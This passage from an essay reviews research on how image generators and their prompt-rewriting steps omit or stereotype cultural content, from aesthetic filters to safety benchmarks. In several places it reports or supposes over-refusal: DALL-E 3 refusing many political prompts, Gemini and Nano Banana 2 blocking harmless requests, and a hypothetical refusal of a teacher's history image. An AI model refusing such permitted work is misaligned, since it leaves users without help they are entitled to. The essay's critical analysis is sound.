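Pouget and colleagues recommend training on the worldwide pictures first and then briefly on English ones. Models trained this way matched or beat the English-only models on the standard tests and still did better on the cultural ones. The team tested this remedy on recognition models but did not train an image generator.

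Developers also filter pictures by attractiveness. LAION, the non-profit group behind the collection, used a program called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to select pictures that were then used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the program learned mainly from ratings by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Thirty-five of the 2,289 European paintings reached a score of 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" pictures, but none of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas or the 13,054 works of Islamic art did.

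Western bias is only part of the explanation, because none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either. The program seems to score paintings and photographs higher than objects, and the museum's African collection consists largely of objects. LAION's largest selection used a lower cut-off of 4.5, which more than half of the African and Islamic works would have passed. A strict cut-off could therefore remove nearly all pictures of a community's carvings or textiles even if a looser one would keep most of them. Developers could check for this by comparing the images that pass with those that don't, as Taylor and colleagues did.

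### Knowledge that a plain prompt does not bring out

Models could draw some of the missing elements, such as Juneau and the two-humped camel, when the prompt was specific enough, so these elements had survived the filters. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such failures inside two multilingual models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion.

They collected 7,932 pictures from 15 language regions and wrote two captions for each, a plain description such as "silver milk jug" and a version with a cultural modifier such as "Italian". The models then generated pictures from translated captions, and two automated judges classified each picture as belonging to one of the 15 cultures or as undetermined. With plain captions, the judges identified the right culture for 23.1 per cent of AltDiffusion's pictures and 21.7 per cent of PEA-Diffusion's. With modifiers,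 the figures rose to 44.4 and 35.6 per cent.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have the cultural knowledge but plain prompts activate it too weakly. The rise supports this for some pictures, but the judges still failed to identify more than half of the pictures made with a modifier, so missing knowledge may account for many of the other failures.

To locate the cultural signal, the team examined the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. In each layer of the encoder, a mechanism called attention lets some words affect how the encoder represents others. The team measured how strongly the modifier was connected to the noun in each layer and compared this with the plain prompt. In PEA-Diffusion, the difference peaked at layer 16.

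They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many units, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each unit by multiplying how often it was active for prompts with modifiers by how strongly it responded, and discarded units that also responded strongly to plain nouns. This left a few units for each culture, which they call culture-sensitive neurons, and these differed between cultures.

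When the team switched these neurons off in PEA-Diffusion, the judges' success rate on prompts with modifiers fell from 35.6 to 7.7 per cent, close to the 6.3 per cent expected from guessing among 16 answers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced it only to 33.0 per cent. The neurons therefore matter for how the model processes a cultural prompt. Because they are in the text encoder, though, the test doesn't show how much information about Italian jugs the rest of the model contains.

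The team tried two remedies. The first multiplied the activity of the culture-sensitive neurons by 1 + *λ* while the model was running. Results improved as *λ* rose to 7 and then got worse. The second added a small module to the chosen layer and trained it on pictures from the collection. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the judges named the right culture. All columns except the last are for plain prompts.

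| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons strengthened | Culture-sensitive neurons strengthened | Trained module | Prompt with modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | 23.1 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 44.4 |
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.7 | 21.0 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 35.6 |

Fifty specialists in cultural studies also rated the improved pictures more culturally relevant than those from other models. For AltDiffusion, however, adding a word to the prompt worked much better than either remedy.

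It is also debatable whether a plain prompt should produce a recognisably national picture. Someone who asks in Turkish for a metal box may just want a metal box, and many boxes in Turkey look like boxes anywhere else. Shi and colleagues observe that stronger settings move pictures towards the typical features of a culture. Using those settings to correct omissions could therefore make flattening worse.

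### How commercial systems rewrite prompts

Prompt revision can add typical features before the prompt reaches the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in the commercial systems DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. Given the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3 rewrote it to put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it added the pyramids. People who use these systems through an ordinary website or app usually can't see the rewritten prompt or turn the rewriting off.

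The team wrote 280 short prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, politics and religion. They submitted each prompt first in English without a country, and then with a country and in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They used 31 combinations of language and place, which they call contexts. Together with the 280 original English prompts, these versions form a benchmark of 8,960 prompts called WORLDVIEW.

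Their first measure, the Contextual Markedness Score, shows how far naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. A language model turns each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *a* is the list for "a living room" and *b* is the list for "a living room in Italy", both after rewriting, then

markedness = 1 − cos(*a*, *b*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The team averaged it over all the prompts for a context.

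The United States had the lowest score in every system, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts came next. So when a prompt for a living room names no country, the systems' rewrite is closest to the one for an American living room. The researchers point out that a high score isn't a fault in itself, because a prompt about Finland should differ from one that names no country. Language may also play a part, since the prompts for the two lowest-scoring countries were in English, like the baseline. It can't explain everything, because Germany had the third-lowest score.

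The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, shows whether a system keeps adding the same few words whatever the subject. The team listed the words that rewriting had added for each context, leaving out place names. They scored each word with a standard formula, TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are common in one context and rare in the others. Then they calculated

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

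Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that is distinctive, meaning it scores above the 75th percentile for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words.

Switzerland and Finland scored highest, and the United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest. Finland scored 0.55 with Swedish prompts in GPT Image 1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. In these contexts, at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts, even those about politics or advertising.

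The ranking depends partly on how the team combined prevalence and spread. They say that flattening requires both to be high, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise contexts where only one is. An ordinary average doesn't penalise these contexts enough to do that, since one with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 scores 0.55, more than one with 0.5 for both. Taking the square root of the product instead would have given the first context 0.42 and the second 0.50. The Swiss and Finnish contexts are like the first, with few distinctive words that turn up nearly everywhere.

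Urman and colleagues summarise their results as the flattening of "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts". The scores fit "non-Anglophone" better than "non-Western", since the most flattened countries are in Europe. The benchmark includes only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon, so it provides little evidence of how these systems would rewrite prompts about the rest of the region, such as one for a wedding in Lagos.

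The team also read the 20 most distinctive words for each context and found many clichés, such as "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. Such additions may count as stereotypes, but they can also cause omissions, because pyramids behind a runner take the place of whatever else a Cairo street might have shown.

DALL-E 3 refused to generate images for 72 per cent of the political prompts about China and 52 per cent of those written in Ukrainian about Ukraine, but for less than 17 per cent of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 did not refuse any prompts.

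### Whether the added words change the pictures

When a cliché appears in both a rewritten prompt and its picture, the image model might have drawn it even without the rewrite. Urman and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it does. They gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewrites to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept all other settings the same. The experiment covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision model described every picture, and the team applied its two measures to the descriptions.

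When the prompts were rewritten, the average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. "Kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and "pub" and "cobblestone" of the British ones, only after rewriting. India was a partial exception because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

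This is good evidence that the rewriting added the kangaroos. It is weaker evidence about why the overall scores rose, because rewritten prompts contain more detail of every kind. A third set of prompts, with equally long but neutral additions, would show how much of the rise came from cultural clichés. The experiment also used only one system's rewritten prompts, although a smaller test with Switzerland gave a similar result.

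Prompt rewriting introduces only some of the clichés. In the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 per cent of the words that distinguished a context's pictures were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts. The rest presumably came from the image models or from errors in the descriptions.

The team also did not measure what disappeared. For each model, they found 13 to 15 words that became significantly more common after rewriting and only one or two that became less common. These words were distinctive of a country, so an ordinary Australian office could disappear from the pictures without changing the list.

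A company could therefore reduce some clichés by changing the instructions to its rewriting model, which would be much cheaper than retraining an image model. The researchers leave this for future work.

### Farms without barns

An earlier experiment did measure elements disappearing. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, had DALL-E 3 draw dairy and pig farms with and without prompt revision, making 100 pictures for each of 48 prompts. To prevent revision, they added a sentence from OpenAI's documentation that asks the system to use the prompt exactly as written. They could check whether this had worked because the system reports the prompt it used.

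With prompt revision, all the pictures for "A dairy farm" showed cows on pasture, and 99 per cent of those for "A pig farm" showed pigs outdoors. The revised prompts described lush grass and pigs wallowing in mud. Without revision, 60 per cent of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors at feed barriers, and 96 per cent of the pig pictures showed pigs indoors, behind metal railings on concrete floors. DALL-E 3 could therefore draw intensive farms, but the revision replaced them with outdoor scenes. This comparison locates an omission more directly than the kangaroo ablation because the same image model drew both sets.

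Asking for accuracy hardly helped. When a prompt asked for what most farms really look like, 94 per cent of dairy pictures and 91 per cent of pig pictures still showed animals outdoors. The sentence meant to stop the prompt from being revised didn't work for these longer prompts.

The team also named countries in its prompts. The table shows the results without revision for "a farm" and "a typical farm", next to the researchers' figures for real farming.

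| Farms | What was counted | "A farm" (%) | "A typical farm" (%) | Real farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, United States | On pasture | 4 | 10 | Under 3% |
| Dairy, Germany | On pasture | 6 | 15 | 50% in 2012, projected to reach 5% by 2025 |
| Dairy, New Zealand | On pasture | 29 | 57 | 99% |
| Pigs, United States | Indoors | 95 | 89 | 98–99% |
| Pigs, Spain | Indoors | 84 | 75 | 94.9% |
| Pigs, Australia | Indoors | 76 | 65 | About 90% |

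With revision, at least 90 per cent of the dairy pictures were pastoral for every country. That share is far too high for the United States but about right for New Zealand, so switching revision off made the New Zealand pictures less accurate. A better remedy would be for the rewriting model to look up how farmers in the named country keep their animals, but the team didn't test this.

Sheng and colleagues describe the pastoral additions as disinformation, which implies intent. They have no evidence of intent, and say they can only speculate about the reasons for the additions because OpenAI hasn't published its full instructions for revising prompts. Their results also come from a 2023 model, and OpenAI's current one may not rewrite farm prompts in the same way.

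### Whether hiding an industry is erasure

The paper's title calls the omission erasure, and at one point Sheng and colleagues list livestock farming among marginalised groups. This is hard to accept, because livestock farming is a large industry and pictures of cows in meadows probably make it look better than it is. A missing barn would not count as erasure under definitions that limit the term to social groups, such as the one by Dev and colleagues.

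The six-part definition by Liu and colleagues is broader because it allows a topic to be the target and doesn't require the harm to fall on whatever is missing. In one of their examples, accounts of colonial history play down the colonising states' role, which harms Indigenous communities rather than those states. Pictures that hide indoor farming could likewise harm the animals kept there, by making their conditions seem less urgent, or mislead people deciding what to buy.

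The definition also requires a past pattern that systems ought not to repeat. Sheng and colleagues have a plausible candidate, since earlier research found that public image collections mostly show farm animals outdoors. Whether that pattern is unjust depends largely on how much the interests of animals and the public's knowledge of farming matter. People who think they matter a great deal can reasonably call the omission erasure, while others may regard it as an ordinary inaccuracy. Either way, it isn't the erasure of a culture, so a study of cultural erasure shouldn't count it as an example.

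The argument that something has been erased is also stronger for some prompts than for others. Images of cows on grass accurately depict dairy farming in New Zealand, so they leave out nothing important. The researchers acknowledge that intensive farming is less common in most developing countries, so the right mixture is unclear for "A dairy farm" with no country. A hundred images of meadows leave out the way most cows live in industrialised countries, but a hundred images of barns would leave out many other farms.

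### Rewriting prompts to restore a missing item

Rewriting a prompt can also supply facts that an image model lacks. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts that name an item, such as a hangari, a Korean earthenware jar. A program looks the item up on Wikipedia, and on the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model rewrites the prompt using this material, then scores it out of 10 on each of five qualities: clarity, background, the item's purpose, visual detail, and comparison with a familiar object. It suggests improvements and tries again until the total passes 40 or it has made five attempts.

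The researchers tested the method with Stable Diffusion 2 on 25 items from each of eight countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam. Sixty-six people who came from these countries or had at least three years' experience of the culture ranked four versions of a picture from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The original prompts had an average rank of 2.73 for how well the picture represented the culture, compared with 2.53 for prompts with the looked-up text pasted in and 2.18 for fully rewritten prompts. But the prompts with pasted text did worse than the original prompts for how well the picture matched its description (2.66 against 2.53), which suggests that irrelevant facts can make an image model follow a description less closely.

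The fully rewritten prompt beat the original in 61 per cent of direct comparisons, a modest improvement. The gain was larger for items whose names were rare in Re-LAION's captions. This suggests that a good description can partly make up for a gap in the training data, because words like "large", "brown" and "jar" appear in many captions even when "hangari" appears in few. For common items, the extra detail sometimes seemed to make pictures worse.

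This is stronger evidence than Nayak and colleagues' experiment with longer prompts because people rated the pictures. But it comes from an old model and covers no country in Africa or Latin America. The method also relies on online descriptions of the item, so it may fail for dishes that only the people who eat them could describe.

Jeong and colleagues and the commercial systems both use a language model to add cultural detail, but their results are very different, perhaps because the kinds of request differ. If a prompt names a hangari, a program can look up what it should look like, and nearly every correct picture will share those features. A prompt like "a lawyer in Finland" has no single correct set of details, and a program that always adds snow will leave out the summer. For such open requests, a rewriting model would need to vary the details in sensible proportions, for example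 by putting a gele in some pictures of a Lagos wedding but not in others. None of these experiments tested such a method.

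## How omission compares with stereotyping and other harms

A program that rewrites prompts to put snow in every picture of Finland replaces an omission with a stereotype. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each does. The longest line of research on this question concerns television, school lessons and sports mascots rather than generated images.

### Women on American television

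In *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), Tuchman compiled other researchers' counts of television characters. Men made up 68 per cent of the characters in American prime-time drama in 1952 and 74 per cent in 1973. Comedies were closer to balance, with 60 per cent men. Women were 51 per cent of the population at the time and well over 40 per cent of the labour force. Tuchman took the phrase "symbolic annihilation" from George Gerbner, who had argued in 1972 that appearing in fiction "signifies social existence" and that absence signifies the opposite.

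Tuchman's version of the idea includes trivialisation and condemnation as well as absence, because the few women on screen often needed rescuing or came to a bad end. The heroine of one police series depended on male colleagues to save her, and working women were more likely than housewives to be villains. A girl watching in 1973 saw few women and saw those few belittled, so we can't tell from the counts whether the scarcity or the belittling did more damage.

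Counts of characters also don't measure effects on viewers. Tuchman supposes that if girls model themselves on television's women, they may expect to be housewives, and she supports this with psychologists' finding that children learn by watching. But in her own figures, the share of women in paid work rose from about a quarter of adult women in 1920 to over half of those aged 18 to 64 in 1976. The share of women on television hardly changed during the later part of that period. Television may have slowed the rise in women's paid work, but it didn't stop it. Gill, in *Gender*, remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of these early analyses.

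### What being left out does to Native Americans

Psychologists have studied the effects of omission more directly among Native Americans, whom American media seldom show. Leavitt, Covarrubias and colleagues (2015) describe a "theory of invisibility", which holds that people whose group is under-represented in the media lack models for how to be a person. They note that media effects are typically small.

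*Oh, the places you'll go* (Fryberg and Eason, 2024) reviews the evidence on Native children. Native characters make up less than 1 per cent of characters in the television, films and games that researchers have counted. In the school standards of the 50 American states, 87 per cent of references to Native Americans place them before 1900. Fryberg and Eason count this as omission too, because it leaves out Native people alive now. In one survey, more than 40 per cent of non-Native respondents agreed that Native people are "people of the past".

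The evidence of harm is stronger for stereotypes than for omission. Experiments have found that seeing Native sports mascots lowers Native students' self-esteem, their sense of their community's worth and their academic ambitions. For omission, Fryberg and Eason's review relies mainly on surveys, and they call the direct evidence "more nascent". Native people who feel that society omits their group and discriminates against it report more anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and less satisfaction with life.

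Feeling ignored may make people depressed, but depressed people may also notice slights that others miss, and a survey can't establish which came first. *Indigenous, Invisible* (2026) deals with this kind of variation in how sensitive Native people are to scarce and inaccurate portrayals. The surveys therefore measure awareness of omission, while part of the worry about generated images is that people won't be aware of it.

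The mascot experiments also compare stereotyping with omission if one group of students sees a mascot and the other sees no picture of Native people. If the students who saw the mascot do worse, the caricature did more harm than showing no picture, at least during the experiment. A short experiment can't test whether seeing caricatures throughout childhood is worse than seeing no depictions of Native people.

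Being left out can also lead people to act. *We Are Still Here* (2023) reports four studies of 11,661 Native American adults. Those who identified more strongly as Native were more likely to notice that society omits their group and to perceive discrimination, and both perceptions were associated with more civic activity, such as campaigning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Native Americans’ Awareness of Omission and Discrimination Fuels Civic Engagement*, one of the surveys asked about a CNN graphic from the 2020 election that listed White, Latino, Black and Asian voters and put Native Americans under "something else". These are again associations, and people who already campaign may be quicker to object to such a graphic. Still, the findings give reason not to assume that people simply accept an omission without responding.

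It is unclear how far these findings apply to generated images. A television network shows the same few characters to millions of people, whereas a user of an image model chooses the subject and may look at the result for a few seconds. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning pupils to see pictures of their own region with local markers present, absent or exaggerated into clichés, and then asking them the questions used in the mascot research. Comparing the second and third groups would show how omission compares with stereotyping, which the older studies did not test.

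### Omissions that build up

One omission can lead to another when one system's output becomes the next system's input. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau in which an image generator made a picture, a captioning program described it, and the generator made a new picture from the description, in a repeating loop. The pictures soon settled on a few generic themes, such as atmospheric cityscapes, however varied the starting prompts were.

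Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that the same thing happened with four other generators and four other captioning models, with longer prompts and with more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, though some runs later jumped to a different generic theme. Hintze attributes the result largely to the training pictures, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

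A Lagos wedding illustrates the likely mechanism. Suppose the first picture includes several geles and the caption reads "guests at a colourful wedding". The generator works from the caption alone, so the geles will survive only if it adds them by default. Without such a default, a detail survives only if the captioning model mentions it and the generator can reproduce it. Clichés tend to meet both conditions, so they are more likely to survive than ordinary local details.

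*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that the pictures in such a loop stop changing much almost at once. From the second round, the similarity between each picture and the one before it was generally above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical. This measure could miss a slow drift, because each picture may closely resemble the last while later pictures look very different from the first.

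Few people would run a hundred rounds in ordinary use. Hintze and colleagues also didn't retrain any model, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when developers train on generated pictures. But a single round is common. For example, the Lens team had a language model write the captions for all its training pictures, and anything those captions left out was harder for the image model to connect with words.

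### When a language brings its clichés

Writing the prompt in a local language might make the picture more local and so restore missing markers. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested how the prompt's language affects the image. SoS stands for "surface over semantics", meaning that the language of the prompt affects the image more than what the prompt asks for. Their English prompts named 171 cultural identities, as in "A photo of a German person", and native speakers translated them into 13 other languages. Seven image models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, then generated images from every version.

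The researchers turned each picture into a list of numbers and compared it with two averages, one of all pictures for the identity named in the prompt and one of all pictures from prompts in the same language:

score = cos(picture, identity average) − cos(picture, language average)

In an invented example, a picture of a German person requested in Chinese has a similarity of 0.60 to the German average and 0.68 to the Chinese-language average. Its score is the first figure minus the second, or −0.08, which means the language influenced the picture more than the nationality did. Six of the seven models had negative average scores. The score agreed with the majority verdict of three human judges on 74 per cent of a sample of 450 pictures.

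To see what the pull looked like, the researchers had a vision model describe the pictures, picked out the words that distinguished each language, and compared them with an existing list of visual stereotypes. For FLUX with Chinese prompts, the words covered 61.9 per cent of the listed Chinese stereotypes. This is a share of the list, not the share of pictures that were stereotypical.

For Finnish, the same model's pictures showed none of the listed stereotypes. But the only visual stereotype listed for Finland is the sauna, and Finnish prompts frequently produced a different one, snowy forests. Trees appeared in more than 68 per cent of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures for these prompts. The commercial systems that Urman and colleagues tested also added snow when given Finnish prompts. A test that looks only for listed stereotypes can therefore miss the main one, just as the results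 of a test for missing markers depend on who wrote the list.

A generated image that places a German in a Finnish forest is both an omission and a stereotype, because it replaces what the prompt asked for with a cliché about another culture. Counting it under only one heading would understate what went wrong.

AltDiffusion was the only model with a positive average score, meaning that the prompt's language influenced its pictures the least. It is also one of the two models that Shi and colleagues found too weak at producing recognisably local pictures from plain prompts. The two findings may describe the same behaviour, which Shi and colleagues regard as missing culture and Holtermann and colleagues as a welcome lack of caricature. Holtermann and colleagues accept that the best score depends on the prompt. In their examples, the language might reasonably affect a picture of "the house of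 the president", but not one of a medieval knight.

### Accurate pictures with stereotyped defaults

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that better models will escape this trade-off by following prompts more closely. It uses sets of three prompts for the same scene, one neutral ("a mover helping with relocation"), one that adds the stereotypical attribute ("a man mover"), and one that adds its opposite ("a woman mover"). An automated judge rated how stereotypical the pictures were on a scale from 0 to 5, and also judged whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives the results for the neutral prompts.

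| Model | Stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures that match the prompt (%) | Requests that produced a picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 3.22 | 77.9 | 100 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2 | 78.8 |

GPT Image 2 matched the prompt almost every time and still had the highest stereotype score. This is possible because a neutral prompt doesn't specify attributes such as gender, so a picture of a male mover fully matches a prompt for a mover. All four models also drew a white couple for "a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony". The fault is visible only to someone who looks at the whole set of pictures, and they can describe it as a stereotype about who gets married outdoors or as the omission of everyone else.

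The scores are high partly because the researchers, who wanted scenes with a stereotyped default, kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. Qwen-Image averaged only 1.62 over the full set. The table is good evidence that close prompt-following doesn't remove such defaults, but it doesn't show how often users encounter them. The gaps between models are also small, and Nano Banana 2's score is hard to compare with the others because some of its pictures are missing, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions.

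Asking for the missing person also often fails. In scenes where all three pictures Qwen-Image drew from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 per cent of the time and requests for its opposite 54 per cent. The model drew the stereotype in 31 per cent of the pictures that were meant to show the opposite. Every "woman mover" in the sample came out as a man. Here the model omits a person whom the prompt explicitly names, and the stereotype appears to displace her, although the researchers note that their grouping shows only a correlation.

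### Corrections that don't know what is missing

Dai and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the neutral prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. When the model was given no further information, it changed the mover to "a professional mover" dressed for work and did not address gender. The pictures became slightly less stereotypical on average, but the share that matched the original prompt fell from 87.5 to 76.4 per cent, and a score combining the two measures fell from 27.4 to 26.6 out of 100. When the model was given the stereotype that the prompt tends to evoke, the combined score rose to 36.0. A second automated judge, used on a smaller sample, did not find a significant improvement in the combined score even with this information, so the gain from naming the stereotype is less certain than the loss from rewriting without it.

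In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, a few weeks after introducing the feature, because users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or America's founding fathers had received pictures of people of several races. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too restrictive and refused some harmless prompts.

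The tuning was meant to correct an omission, since image models had a record of showing mostly white people. But it added people of other races without accounting for the history that made their absence meaningful, so in a picture of Nazi soldiers it created a different omission. A racially mixed German army hides the fact that the regime persecuted many of the groups shown in its uniform.

### What makes one fault worse than another

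No exchange rate converts missing headties into stereotypes. Six considerations help with particular cases, and they apply to both kinds of fault.

How much a fault matters depends partly on whom it affects and how often it occurs. A poor picture matters more when it shows a group that viewers rarely see elsewhere, because it makes up more of what they know about that group. If fewer than one in a hundred characters are Native, few other portrayals can offset a bad one. Frequency matters because showing a cathedral in one picture of Vienna is a reasonable choice, but if nearly all the pictures show one, they leave little room for the rest of the city.

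Omission and stereotyping differ most in how easily users notice them. People usually recognise an insult aimed at them, and the students who built the PLACES dataset readily reported stereotyping and demeaning pictures. Omissions such as the notetakers' missing braille are easier to overlook, and the people best placed to notice them may never see the picture.

Rewording a prompt can correct an omission only if the model can draw the missing item and the user knows to ask for it. Juneau met the first condition, but banku did not. The second is often harder to meet, since a user who has never heard of a gele won't add it to the prompt. An omission that is easy to correct may therefore last longer than a stereotype that is hard to correct, if people complain about the stereotype but don't notice the omission.

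The harm also depends on how the picture is used and what history it repeats. Readers expect different things from an advertisement, a textbook and a police training manual. Leaving out black pudding differs from leaving out porridge because of history, which is also part of Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure. History can make a stereotype worse in the same way.

### A travel advertisement

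Suppose a travel company asks for a poster for a weekend in Vienna and gets a picture that shows the cathedral but leaves out the city's municipal estates. The company can see the result and ask for something else. People expect a travel poster to show the sights, and Vienna doesn't lack other portrayals. It would be hard to name an injustice that the poster continues, so the omission matters very little, even if the model draws the cathedral nearly every time. The main losers may be the owners of less famous attractions, who could miss out on visitors if every company used the same model.

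If the company asks for a poster of Ghana and gets thatched huts at sunset, the stereotype becomes a more serious fault than the omission. The poster's purpose still excuses leaving out Accra's office blocks, but the huts are harder to excuse because they repeat a long habit of showing Africa as poor and rural, and the customers who see them may know little else about Ghana. Adding markers such as drums and patterned cloth would probably make the problem worse, since they would only add detail to the cliché. It would be better to replace the scene with a particular place that Ghanaians would recognise, such as a beach or a market.

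### A picture for a history lesson

Fryberg and Eason recount how the United States Army's 7th Cavalry came to the Pine Ridge Reservation in 1890 to suppress a religious movement. The soldiers disarmed the Lakota and then killed between 150 and 300 people, many of them women and children. The Army gave soldiers Medals of Honor, and history textbooks called the event the "Battle" of Wounded Knee.

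Suppose a teacher asks an image model for a picture of Wounded Knee and gets two lines of armed men firing at each other in the snow. The uniforms, rifles and weather might all be right, but the picture would make a massacre look like a fair fight by leaving out the women and children and the fact that the Army had disarmed the Lakota. Unlike a breakfast or a street scene, this event has a documentary record that establishes what a picture of it should reflect, so a single image could support a claim of erasure.

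Nearly every consideration makes this picture's omission more serious than the Vienna poster's. The picture affects Lakota pupils and shapes what their classmates believe about them. The pupils are looking at it to learn what happened, so they can't be expected to notice what is missing. The teacher may not notice either, having learned the same version at school. The picture also repeats an omission that textbooks made for generations.

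Some viewers may prefer the omission. *Erasing and Dehumanizing Natives* proposes that the oppression of Native people threatens some Americans' good opinion of their country, and that stories which erase Native people protect that opinion. If this theory about motives is right, user complaints will be a poor guide to how serious the omission is.

The usual corrections would not help much. Mixing the races of the cavalrymen without checking the historical record would repeat Gemini's mistake. Feathered headdresses would add a cultural marker but make the victims look like warriors in a Western. The teacher needs a picture based on the record, and writing "massacre" in the prompt might produce something closer to it. But that word could also lead a cautious system to refuse the request, and a rule against violent images would then leave the teacher with the less accurate picture.

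### What safety tests look for

Developers use safety tests to decide what a model should refuse to draw, and these tests mostly concern what a picture contains. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) built *CuRSE-Bench*, a safety test for harms that outsiders overlook. Its 10,709 culture-specific prompts describe scenes that look ordinary to most people but carry an insulting, political or otherwise harmful meaning in one of six regions. Another 2,648 prompts describe harms that anyone would recognise.

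The benchmark sorts harms into ten categories: hate, political, religious, sexual, mockery, privacy, violence, self-harm, fraud and disturbing content. Erasure isn't among them. Jang and colleagues took the categories from earlier safety evaluations of image models, so their benchmark is probably not the only one that omits it.

The method would have trouble finding omissions even if it had an eleventh category for them. Each culture-specific prompt starts from a "harm vector", which pairs a visible element with its documented harmful meaning and at least two sources. A program then splits the prompt into its subject, objects, situation, clothing and setting, and a language model rates how strongly the scene shows the harm. This scheme can handle a far-right symbol on a jacket but not a missing gele, because the program lists only what is in the scene.

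The design works for the harms it covers. The rating model scored culture-specific prompts an average of 0.82 points higher out of 10 when it was told to judge as an expert on the relevant region. For harms that anyone would recognise, its ratings were roughly the same with or without that instruction. Knowing a culture evidently helps a judge see what is offensive in a picture. Similarly, in workshops that Rastogi and colleagues held in Nigeria, some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

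A practical reason for the emphasis on what is present is that a filter can protect users from a hateful symbol by blocking the picture, but it can't supply a missing element such as porridge. Filters can also add to omission, as when Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for about a fifth of the prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench. To test for omission, a developer would need to use quality-testing methods, listing the expected elements and counting how often they appear across many pictures.

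### Whether omission is only a fault in quality

Given that overlap with quality testing, one could object that omissions need not be called harms. A model that draws a burger for vada pav has arguably made the same sort of mistake as one that draws a hand with six fingers, and developers want to fix both whatever they are called. If every missing dish is a harm, the word may also seem less serious when applied to fraud and sexual abuse. The psychological evidence gives the objection some support, since the effects of media are typically small and the findings about omission come from people who have experienced it all their lives rather than in one picture.

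For many omissions, such as the missing plantain, the objection is correct. But missing dishes spoil pictures for some people far more than others, unlike six-fingered hands, which spoil them for everyone. DALL-E 3, for instance, drew American dishes correctly far more often than Cameroonian ones. Shelby and colleagues call this quality-of-service harm. This difference supports a claim of unequal service without evidence about self-esteem, but it does not by itself support a claim of erasure.

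The objection also depends on ordinary quality work finding the fault. It may do so when a prompt names a specific item, because a tester can see that the picture shows a burger instead. When the prompt is open-ended, a developer could keep improving how well pictures match prompts while stereotyped defaults remained, as they did in GPT Image 2.

A weaker reply is that people make so many pictures that even a tiny effect from each could add up. But most of those pictures have little to do with any neglected culture, and the effects of repeated exposure may level off instead of accumulating. The argument also applies equally to stereotypes, so it gives no reason to rank one harm above the other.

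The choice of label matters most clearly when a developer can't fix every omission at once. If omissions are only faults in quality, it makes sense to start with the items users request most, which would probably put another shape of Italian pasta ahead of a Cameroonian stew. A history of neglect is a reason to start with the stew, because that neglect helps explain why so few people request it.
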